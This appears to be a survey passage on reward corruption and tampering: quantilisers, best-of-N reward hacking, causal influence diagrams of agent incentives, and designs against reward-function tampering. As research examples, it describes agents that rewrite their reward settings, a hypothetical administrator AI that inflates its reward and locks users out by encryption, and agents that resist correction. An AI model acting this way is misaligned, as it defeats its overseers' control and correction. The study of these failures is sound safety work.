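If a designer knows how often a judge makes mistakes, the agent can correct for them on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, where a vision model judges whether the agent has completed its task. Suppose the judge passes 20% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones. Scoring each pass as 1.14 and each rejection as −0.29 gives failures an average score of 0 and successes an average of 1. This works only while the error rates stay the same. If the agent finds a screen that the judge always passes, the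 correction makes that screen even more rewarding.

An agent also has to act on what it learns from a cross-check. In Nik Khah's scorekeeper game, the language models had to choose, in a separate prompt, between two new buttons that the same scorekeeper had reported on. If the scorekeeper was a liar, it always reported the opposite of the truth, so the right choice was the button with the bad report. Even in games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they chose the button with the good report more than 80% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B, another open model from 2024, did better but still chose correctly in fewer than half of these games. The models might do better if they had room to reason in writing.

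### Quantilisation

Often a designer can supply only an ordinary reward signal. For this case, Everitt and colleagues adapt the *quantiliser*, a method that Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

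This limits the harm from mistakes in the utility function. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as an agent that follows the base distribution. So if some actions cause harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

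In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent first walks at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random, goes there and stays. This requires an easy environment, where the agent can stay in any state and high rewards are common.

Suppose there are N states, of which at most q are corrupt, and the designers have not certified any as safe. The bound on regret follows in four steps:

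1. At least (1 − δ)N states have an intended reward of δ or more, because high rewards are common.
2. At most q of the states on the agent's list are corrupt. With probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)N), it picks a sound one, which is worth at least δ. (A corrupt state with a falsely low reading drops off the list, but it also uses up part of the limit q, so the bound still holds.)
3. The agent's expected reward per step is then at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N)). The most that any policy can earn is 1, so the regret per step is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).
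4. A higher threshold selects better states but leaves fewer of them, which makes a corrupt one more likely. Write x for 1 − δ and c for q/N. The expression to maximise is (1 − x)(1 − c/x) = 1 + c − x − c/x, which is largest when x = √c. Its value is then (1 − √c)².

With δ = 1 − √(q/N), the average regret per step is therefore at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06, whereas the RL and CR agents can lose almost 1 per step under the same assumptions. The square root makes the guarantee weaken quickly as corruption spreads. The bound is 0.36 if 4% of states are corrupt and 0.91 if half are, as may happen when the robot can jam its sensor in any room.

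In the five-room house, the best threshold is about 0.37, so the robot picks at random from rooms B, C, D and E. If A and E are corrupt, it earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.2 for a robot that always picks E. If all the sensors work, it earns 0.7 on average, but always picking E would earn 1.

Choosing at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers; it would not help if they were scattered by chance. Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but very slow on certain lists. If the list is shuffled first, nobody can supply an order that is sure to be slow.

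### Other kinds of randomness

Many learning programs already choose some actions at random, but neither *ε-greedy* nor *softmax* agents get the same protection by doing so. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε takes any action at random. A softmax agent gives every action some chance and favours those with higher estimated values.

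A robot might have 100 possible actions, one leading to a sound room worth 0.9 and the other 99 to a corrupt room that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. Both agents prefer the 99 actions, and even an action picked entirely at random leads to the corrupt room 99% of the time, so their regret is close to 0.9 per step however random they are. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.5 randomises over the sources of reward, here the two rooms, rather than the actions that lead to them, so its expected regret is 0.45.

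This becomes harder when the agent has to keep moving to earn reward, because it must then choose between policies, and a hundred high-scoring policies may all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The general quantiliser therefore assigns each policy its own set of states, and no two sets overlap. Every state in a set must provide a large enough share of that policy's reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy that state is assigned to.

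Theorem 28 gives this agent an average regret of at most 1 − δ(1 − q/M), where M is the number of states in all the sets together and δ can't exceed the average reward of the chosen policies. If a robot spends nine-tenths of its time travelling between rewarding rooms, δ is at most 0.1 and the bound is at least 0.9. The agent can also only be run on tiny problems, since it has to evaluate every fixed policy, and a five-by-five grid with five moves has about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them. Everitt and colleagues present the agent as a theoretical device and leave a practical approximation to future work.

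### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser in *AIXIjs* on a five-by-five grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. A single corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows the average intended reward per step, and its last row gives the values expected from the quantiliser's definition. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and include the rest, so the agent should choose with equal probability among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

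| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Predicted for any of these thresholds | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilisers earned at least 70 times as much reward as it did. Their results were close to the prediction but varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because an agent that picks one tile and stays there earns either about 0.9 or nothing.

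With one goal tile, the quantiliser should have earned about 0.45 at every threshold, but its reward fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rose. Chance can't explain this, since the standard error of the lowest figure is only about 0.02. An agent that settles on either the goal tile or the corrupt tile observes a reward of at least 0.9 per step, but the average observed reward at the lowest threshold was 0.838. This suggests that the program did not simply pick a tile and stay there. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles, but neither they nor the *AIXIjs* project page explains why. The conference version of the paper includes only the results for four goal tiles.

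The experiment also does not test the theorem's bound. The theorem assumes that at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, but most tiles in this grid are worth 0.1.

### Quantilisation in practice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the base distribution. The quantiliser imitated only the demonstrations that scored best on a flawed reward function. In a simulated hopping task, this function rewarded leaning forward, although the aim was to move forward without falling. The other tasks were driving a car up a hill and playing pinball, where an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

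In all three tasks, an agent that maximised the flawed reward exploited it and did badly at the real task, while the quantilisers did better. But in two of the tasks, the quantilisers did slightly worse than a simpler method, which imitated all the demonstrations and ignored the reward. In the hopping task, a quantiliser that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat this method.

Carey also proved that quantilisation gives the best guarantee if there is a limit on how far the reward function can underrate an action, however much it overrates others. If only overrating is limited, either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. Of the three tasks, only pinball met the condition for quantilisation, and quantilisation did not beat imitation there.

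*Best-of-N sampling*, a close relative of quantilisation, is now common in language models. A model writes N responses and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The chance of getting any particular response is at most N times what it would be with a single draw, which is the same limit that a quantiliser has when it picks from the top 1/N. Increasing N raises the scores but weakens this limit. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that, with errors in 25% of the preference labels, quality declined once N passed 16.

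Several newer methods make the choice less extreme. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes drawing a random number of responses, so the developer has only one setting to adjust. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer rule on models that control robots. The program chose at random among 75 candidate actions, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the best one. No degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the overall benefit was modest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism about the scores instead of randomness, and argues that reward models may not be wrong in the worst possible ways.

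*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that users of any adjustable method of this kind can keep improving apparent performance by narrowing the range of choices, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI is more optimistic on this last point, because a quantiliser will probably not hand its decisions to a maximiser if the base distribution makes that very unlikely. Taylor's results also show that quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

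How to train a capable quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect quantilisation to be worth its drawbacks, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is sound. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan, since this need not reduce performance over short periods.

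## Reading incentives from causal influence diagrams

Cross-checking and random choice limit how much an agent loses to false rewards, but they don't show whether the agent would gain by making a reward false. That depends on which parts of the environment the agent can affect and which parts affect its reward. A *causal influence diagram* can give each part its own node, whereas an MDP combines them into a single state. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) showed how to read an agent's possible incentives from the arrows between nodes.

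### Nodes, arrows and tables

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. *Decision nodes* are the agent's choices, *utility nodes* are the quantities whose sum it maximises, and *chance nodes* are everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, so changing X from outside may change Y. The arrows never form a loop, so changing Y from outside does not change X. An arrow into a decision node is called an *information link* and means that the agent observes the node at the other end before it decides.

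The graph contains no quantities. A *parameterisation* adds a set of possible values for each node and a probability table for each node except the decisions. A node's table lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows into that node. A decision node has no table because the agent's policy supplies these probabilities instead.

The causal influence diagram of a three-step MDP has a row of state nodes, S₁, S₂ and S₃, with a reward node under each, R₁, R₂ and R₃. Arrows run from each state to the next and from each state to its reward. The decision D₁ has an arrow into S₂, and D₂ has one into S₃. Information links run into each decision from every state and reward the agent has observed so far. The diagram has one state node for each time step, rather than one for each possible state as in the usual drawing of an MDP, so a house with a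 thousand possible states still needs only three state nodes.

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, Everitt and colleagues represent them with an unobserved node Θ, which has arrows into the states that depend on them. The agent starts with a prior over Θ and learns about it from experience. No arrows lead into Θ, so the agent can't change it. D₁ can't change S₁ or R₁ either, but it can affect S₂ and, through S₂, everything later. The reward function is implicit in the tables for R₁, R₂ and R₃, which no decision can change, so a modeller has to make it a node to represent tampering with it.

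### A recommender with numbers

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a program that chooses posts for a user and maximises clicks. The diagram has five nodes:

- The user's *original opinions* affect the program's profile of the user and the user's later opinions.
- The *profile* has an information link to the decision.
- The *posts* are the decision, and they affect both the user's later opinions and the clicks.
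- The *influenced opinions* are the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and they affect the clicks.
- The *clicks* are the utility.

The original example has no numbers. For illustration, suppose half the users start out moderate and half partisan, and the profile is always right. The recommender can show balanced or polarising posts. Polarising posts turn a moderate user partisan with 60% probability, and nothing else changes anyone's opinions. The table gives the clicks per 100 posts.

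| Posts | User is moderate after seeing them | User is partisan after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 30 |
| Polarising | 20 | 90 |

Balanced posts get 50 clicks from a user who starts out moderate, and polarising posts get 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 90 = 62. Balanced posts get 30 clicks from a partisan user, and polarising posts get 90. The optimal policy therefore shows everyone polarising posts, for an average of 76 clicks. If posts could not change opinions, the optimal policy would show moderate users balanced posts, and the average would be 70.

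### Four kinds of incentive

The definitions changed between 2019 and 2021, and the table gives the 2021 names. A *directed path* is a route that follows the arrows forwards. A *useless information link* is one from an observation that can't improve the decision.

| Concept | Question | Condition on the graph | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | X is not an effect of the decision, and it can carry information, beyond the agent's other observations, about a utility that the decision affects | Observation incentive (2019) |
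| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path leads from X to the decision after the removal of useless information links | None; new in 2020 |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also set X? | A directed path leads from X to a utility after the same removal | Intervention incentive (2019) |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility | Control incentive (2020) |

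The condition for value of information uses a test called *d-separation*. Two nodes are d-separated if every route between them is blocked. Information can pass along an arrow in either direction. Rain wets the ground, so wet ground is evidence of rain. Observing the middle node of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the route. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the route is blocked unless someone observes B or one of its effects. For example, a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. News of an earthquake is normally no evidence about burglars, but once we know the alarm has sounded, that news makes a burglar less likely.

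In another example from the 2019 paper, a program recommends a calorie intake based on a step count. If the program also receives an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone, that estimate is useless, because its only connection to the user's fitness is through the step count, which the program already observes.

In the recommender's graph, the profile passes the test, but with the numbers above it is worth nothing, because the optimal policy shows polarising posts to everyone. The profile becomes valuable if polarising posts convert only 20% of moderate users. These posts then get just 34 clicks from users who start out moderate, so the best policy shows those users balanced posts and averages 70 clicks across all users. Without the profile, the best policy shows everyone polarising posts and averages 62 clicks, so the profile is worth 8 clicks.

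A response incentive can be desirable, as when a system responds to its shutdown button. It can also exist without value of information. In a fairness example from the 2021 paper, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects grades only through which school applicants attend. A change in race could then change the prediction through the school, so there can be a response incentive on race. But once the program has the school, race adds no useful information.

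*Value of control* does not depend on what the agent can do. If the recommender could make every user partisan, it would average 90 clicks, so control over the influenced opinions is worth 14. Control over the original opinions is also worth 14, even though they form before the recommender chooses its posts. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that the 2019 definitions therefore overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. By those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. They introduced the control incentive to cover only what the agent can influence. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues renamed it the "instrumental control incentive" and returned to decision analysts' long-standing names for the two older concepts.

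### Computing an instrumental control incentive

An *instrumental control incentive* is the formal version of an instrumental goal. The definition treats the agent's decision as two copies, one that affects the world only through the variable X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

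In symbols, let U be the total utility, and let X_d be the value that X would have if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is then the utility if X had that value but the actual decision stayed the same in all other respects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, the agent can make some observation o for which some alternative decision d gives

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π\*[U | o].

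Evaluating this expression requires knowing what would have happened to the same user under a different decision, which can't be worked out from outcome frequencies alone. The 2020 and 2021 papers therefore replace each probability table with a function of the node's causes and a random input.

For a user who starts out moderate, with the 60% conversion rate, the optimal policy is to show polarising posts, for an expected 62 clicks. This is the right-hand side. If d is "balanced", the user still receives polarising posts, but their opinions develop as if the posts had been balanced, so they stay moderate. That gives 20 clicks. The difference of 42 clicks comes from the change in opinions. The recommender's overall gain from being able to change opinions is smaller, 62 − 50 = 12 clicks, because without that ability it would switch to balanced posts, which would give 50. For the user's original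 opinions, the difference is zero because no decision changes them.

The definition uses "≠" rather than ">" because influence can raise or lower utility. With a 20% conversion rate, the optimal policy shows moderate users balanced posts and gets 50 clicks. If their opinions developed as if the posts had been polarising, it would get 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46. This difference also counts as an incentive on opinions, but here the recommender gains by leaving them unchanged.

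### What a missing path proves

Suppose X does not lie on any directed path from the decision to a utility. Then either no directed path leads from the decision to X, so X_d is the same for every d, or no directed path leads from X to a utility, so changing X leaves every utility unchanged. In both cases U_{X_d} = U, whatever the tables contain. The criterion is therefore *sound*, meaning that no parameterisation produces the incentive if the path is missing.

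If there is such a path, the incentive may or may not exist. The criterion is *complete*, meaning that at least one parameterisation of the graph produces the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing one. Every variable can be 0 or 1. Each node on the path copies the node before it, and all other nodes are 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the optimal decision is 1 and the utility is 1. If X instead behaves as if the decision were 0, the utility is 0. Completeness therefore rules out a sharper test that uses only the graph, but a real system with such a path may still lack the incentive. If polarising posts never changed anyone's opinions, for example, the recommender's graph could still have the same arrows, but there would be no instrumental goal to change opinions.

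The other three criteria are also sound and complete. The criterion for value of information was already known to be sound, but a 1999 attempt to prove it complete showed only that a variable could be statistically related to utility, not that observing it could raise expected utility. As far as Everitt and colleagues know, theirs is the first correct proof of completeness.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria can overestimate incentives, but suggested that almost all parameterisations probably produce an incentive that the graph permits. This is plausible for instrumental control, where the two sides would usually be equal only by exact coincidence, but it is wrong for value of information. In the recommender, the profile is worthless whenever the conversion rate is above about 43%, and it stays worthless under small changes to the other numbers.

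### Removing a path

A designer can therefore rule out an incentive without knowing any probabilities, by making sure the path is missing. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The influenced opinions then have no arrow into the utility. With the numbers above, the recommender expects 20 clicks if it shows polarising posts to a moderate user, so it chooses balanced ones. The average falls from 76 clicks to 70.

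This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. If the model learns from users whose opinions have already shifted, it may predict 62 clicks for polarising posts shown to a moderate user. The recommender will then behave exactly as before, even though its graph has no path through influenced opinions. Carey and colleagues warn about such proxies and suggest training the model on users who have each seen only one post.

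If people read the answers of a question-answering system that is rewarded for being right, the system may have an instrumental goal to affect the world. For example, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt within a week could frighten investors and cause the bankruptcy. In Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* design, the operators toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, they read the answer, and the reward is 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and gives a reward of 1 or −1. Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram of each case in 2019. The heads diagram has no arrows into the reward, and the tails diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world, so neither has a path from the answer through the world to the reward.

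### When a diagram misleads

The guarantee depends on the graph being correct. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the assumptions in a causal diagram lie in its missing arrows. Omitting an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another, whereas including it still allows the effect to be zero.

Data on past decisions may not reveal a mistake in a causal influence diagram. Suppose a decision determines X, and X determines the utility. If a modeller draws arrows from the decision to both X and the utility, but none from X to the utility, the diagram can fit all the data and still fail to show the incentive on X. To find the error, someone has to change X independently of the decision. Everitt and colleagues note that the problem is less severe when the causal relationships follow from design choices, such as what the objective takes as its input.

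Value of control is useful here because it identifies variables the agent would gain from influencing if it found a way the modeller had missed. Running arbitrary code in Super Mario is an example. A designer whose diagram of the game omits the arrow from the player's moves to the scoring program will find no instrumental control incentive on that program, but will still find value of control.

An agent also acts on its own beliefs rather than on the analyst's graph. If the recommender estimates that polarising posts convert 60% of moderate users when the true figure is 20%, it will show those posts and get 34 clicks instead of 50. An agent could even act on a causal path that exists only in its learned model, a risk that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge for their boxed agent.

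The opposite can happen too, since the definitions assume optimal policies and a trained agent's policy may not be optimal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick it up more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A training method that optimises only immediate performance can hide an incentive that is present.

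The criteria also cover only one decision by one agent. An analyst can apply them to an MDP by fixing the policy for all decisions but one, or by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes a case where the first approach fails. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them, having learned to predict the reward. In a diagram of the actor's decision, the action leads directly to the score, and no path to the actor's utility runs through the state of the environment. But the actor still learns to steer the state towards high reward, because the critic has learned which actions do so. So when another part of the system adapts, an agent may learn to influence a variable even if the diagram shows no path to its utility through that variable.

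### Later work

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) leaves the environment as it is and changes what the agent maximises. The designer picks a baseline action and a "delicate" variable that the agent should not use. A simulation scores each action as if the delicate variable had developed under the baseline. If the baseline is balanced posts, showing a moderate user polarising posts scores 20 and showing balanced posts scores 50, so the recommender chooses balanced posts. The method requires a causal model that can predict what users would think under the baseline.

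The method removes the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions, but it can still change them as a side effect. If polarising posts got 55 clicks from users who stayed moderate, the recommender would show those posts and 60% of moderate users would turn partisan, even though their shift added nothing to its score. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduced *impact incentives*, which cover such side effects as well as deliberate influence.

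*Discovering Agents* (2022) addresses the problem of drawing the graph correctly with three algorithms. The first uses experiments to build a causal graph that also shows how the rule behind each variable depends on the others. The second uses this graph to identify the decisions and utilities, and the third translates in the opposite direction. For example, an experimenter could raise the conversion rate from 20% to 60%, retrain the recommender and see whether it treats moderate users differently. If it does, this is evidence that the choice of posts is a decision made for its consequences. The algorithms can also be used to check an existing diagram.

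Other researchers have extended the formalism to several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) developed *causal games* partly as a basis for this extension, since existing work on incentives covered only one agent making one decision. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) adds uncertainty about the causal structure. Incentives are also difficult to analyse when a single agent makes several decisions. A complete criterion for value of information exists if the agent remembers enough of what it knew and did earlier, but Carey could offer only a step towards one for the general case.

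*MONA* (2025) applies the single-decision criterion to a training method in which each action receives only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths lead from an action through all later states to all later rewards, so the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on each of those states and rewards. Under MONA, it permits one only on the state that the action immediately produces and on that step's reward and approval.

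In 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* used causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds utility nodes to a causal graph based on which variables contribute value of their own, which leaves less to the modeller's judgement. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the 2021 analysis as a way to find the incentives a system already has, and proposes instead to install incentives in a running agent and measure whether its behaviour changes. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect on this measure, even if it has been carefully described.

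## Preventing an agent from changing its reward function

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues applied the test for instrumental goals to an agent's own reward function. They treated the function as a part of the environment that the agent can change, and looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by changing it. A designer could instead encrypt the reward program or lock it away, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold as agents become more capable.

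### An MDP with a modifiable reward function

The model splits the reward function into a fixed formula R and a *parameter* Θ, which contains the adjustable settings. The *intended parameter*, Θ\*, contains the settings that match what the users want. It never changes, and the agent can't observe it. The *implemented parameter*, Θ_t, contains the settings in the program at step t. If S_t is the rest of the state, the observed reward is

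R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t),

and the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ\*).

Users may correct the implemented parameter when they notice that it differs from what they want. The agent's actions may also change it, either directly or by influencing the users' corrections.

In the causal influence diagram, the state S_t and the reward function's parameters Θ_t both have arrows into the reward R_t, and the action A₁ has arrows into S₂ and Θ₂. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents doing the task, and the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ represents tampering. Because of the second path, an agent can have an instrumental goal to change the reward function. It may lack this goal, for example if the function already gives the highest possible reward in every state.

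### Rocks and diamonds

The 2019 version of the paper illustrates the model with a small grid, where an agent can bring one diamond and three rocks to a goal area. Its reward at each step is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The users want diamonds but not rocks, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program starts with these settings. However, each setting has its own tile on the grid and switches between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on that tile.

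The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things, assuming the goal area has room for everything. In each row, the agent does whatever earns the most reward under the implemented settings.

| Implemented settings (diamond, rock) | What the agent brings | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 (unchanged) | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1, +1 | Everything | 4 | −2 |
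| −1, +1 | The rocks | 3 | −3 |
| −1, −1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the episode is long enough for the extra reward to make up for the detour, a standard agent that maximises observed reward walks to the rock tile, switches the setting to +1 and brings everything. It then receives a reward of 4 per step, but the users would have been better off if it had done nothing.

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter give a less artificial example. While monitoring a suspicious process, an automated system administrator finds a variable in the computer's memory that almost perfectly matches its reward. It discovers that changing this variable can raise its reward far beyond the normal range. It then encrypts the system with its own key so that nobody can lower the value.

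### Judging futures by the present reward function

At step t, a standard agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

R(S_t; Θ_t) + R(S_{t+1}; Θ_{t+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

where m is the last step. Each future state counts for whatever the reward function will give at that time. *Current-reward-function optimisation* replaces every future parameter with the present one:

R(S_t; Θ_t) + R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + … + R(S_m; Θ_t).

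The present parameter is already in place when the agent acts, so no action can change it. In the grid, bringing only the diamond scores 1 per step under the present settings, and switching the rock setting and bringing everything scores 1 − 3 = −2 under those same settings, so the agent brings only the diamond.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use this method. He applied it to "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. Daniel Dewey made a related proposal in 2011, for agents that score predicted futures with a utility function instead of receiving a reward signal. Everitt and Hutter describe the difference between the two sums as simulating future evaluations versus evaluating simulated futures.

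The method requires *query access* to the reward function, meaning the agent can calculate the reward for any state without visiting it. This is often feasible because the function is usually a program on a nearby computer. The program's input must also match the way the agent represents the world, so a designer may have to train the reward function on the agent's representation.

An agent that plans with a learned model can still learn to change its reward function. Many such agents predict both the next state and the next reward, then choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one steps on the rock tile by accident a few times and then receives a reward for each rock it delivers. A good model will learn to predict more reward after stepping on the tile, and the agent will start to do so deliberately. The present reward function, by contrast, would not score a rock any higher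 after the agent steps on the tile.

### Planning around a change of goal

The agent may still undo its own work if the parameter changes between steps, because it judges futures by Θ_t at one step and by Θ_{t+1} at the next. For instance, it may fill the goal area with rocks and then have to remove them. This is called *time-inconsistency*. In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person who keeps booking dentist appointments but always cancels them at the last moment because something else then seems more important.

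An agent can handle possible changes to its reward function in two ways. An *aware* agent takes into account that its future actions will follow its future reward function, while an *unaware* agent plans as if they will all follow the present one. Both score the future only by the present function, so they differ only in what they predict about their own behaviour.

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the shortest route to the diamond crosses the rock tile. If the agent takes this route, the diamond is in the goal area for the last 15 steps. A longer route avoids the tile, but the diamond is then there for only 13 steps. If the agent crosses the tile, it will later fetch the three rocks, which will be in the goal area for the last 9, 6 and 3 steps, or 18 in total.

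| Agent | Predicted score for the short route | Predicted score for the long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 + 18 = 33 | 13 | Short |
| Unaware | 15 | 13 | Short |
| Aware | 15 − 18 = −3 | 13 | Long |

The standard agent takes the short route mainly for the rewards it will get for the rocks. The unaware agent takes that route only to save time, since it predicts that it will leave the rocks alone. But once it has crossed the tile, its current rock setting is +1, so it fetches the rocks anyway. Both agents end with a total intended reward of −3. Removing the motive for tampering therefore doesn't prevent an agent from changing its reward function by accident.

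The aware agent plans backwards from the end of the episode. It first calculates which final action it would take in every possible state and under every possible parameter. It uses these results to work out the action before that, and so on back to the present. At each stage, it scores the outcome by the parameter in place at that stage.

### Omohundro's argument and correction by users

The aware agent protects its goal from modification, as Omohundro argued advanced systems would. In the diagram, this instrumental goal follows the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The agent's action affects the next reward parameter, which affects its next action and so the state that the current reward function evaluates. Bill Hibbard and, separately, Everitt and others later proved formal versions of Omohundro's argument.

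This protects the reward function from accidents and hackers, but it also preserves mistakes. Suppose the designers meant to set the rock parameter to −1 but typed +1. Under the present settings, a goal area with everything in it scores 4 per step. If the users correct the mistake, the agent will later keep only the diamond there, which scores 1. The aware agent therefore expects to lose 3 per step if the mistake is corrected, and it will accept any smaller loss to prevent the correction.

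The unaware agent predicts that it will bring everything whether or not the users correct it. It expects a reward of 4 per step in both cases, so it has no reason to resist or seek the correction. After the correction, it starts to follow the new settings.

Everitt and Hutter pointed out in 2018 that the argument works differently for a standard agent, which aims for a high observed reward whether or not its reward function changes. Even if such an agent plans around its own future behaviour, it will protect this aim but not the reward function. Planning ahead therefore protects a reward function only when combined with current-reward-function optimisation.

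### What an unaware agent still gets wrong

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if its users can correct it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three parts of corrigibility: the agent should tolerate changes to its objective, maintain its users' ability to make them, and avoid starting processes that nobody can change later. An unaware agent has only the first property.

For example, an agent could start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It may know that the users want only a million diamonds and will change its reward function once they have them. But under its current reward function, more diamonds are always better, so it starts the process. The users can later correct the agent, but that does not stop the process. Helper programs that the agent builds raise the same problem, because correcting the agent may not correct them.

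An unaware agent may steal even though it knows that its users disapprove, if its reward function does not yet penalise theft. It stops only when somebody notices and updates the function. An agent that anticipated the update might not start. The unaware agent also does not repair a broken correction channel, because it does not anticipate future corrections.

Designers can try to add these protections to the reward function itself, for example by penalising the agent for stepping on the parameter tiles. In the route example, any penalty of more than 2 would make the unaware agent take the long way round. In an open-ended environment, it is much harder to list every action that might damage the reward process or take control away from users.

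The unaware agent belongs to a wider family of designs. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes methods with three aims. The first is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The second is to make the agent act as if some event could never happen. The third is a seamless transition between reward functions, in which the agent behaves as if it did not expect the change, as an unaware agent does by construction.

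*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses two diagrams, one for how the agent learns about the world and one for how it plans. The designer edits the planning diagram so that certain variables no longer matter to the agent. Deleting all the utility nodes would always achieve this, but the agent's behaviour would then have no connection to its reward function. The difficulty is removing the unwanted motive while keeping the agent as useful as possible.

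### Three assumptions about the reward function

The unaware agent has no instrumental goal of changing its reward function if the function is private, uninformative and state-based. The grid can show what happens when each of these assumptions fails.

*Private* means that the implemented parameter affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The parameter is not private if, for example, a neighbour can read the reward program and gives a second diamond to any agent whose rock setting is +1. The agent can then get two diamonds by switching the setting. Two diamonds score 2 per step under its current reward function, so it tampers. Afterwards it also brings the three rocks, and the intended reward falls to 2 − 3 = −1. Similarly, in open-source game theory, players can read each other's programs and may have to change their own reward functions to make good contracts.

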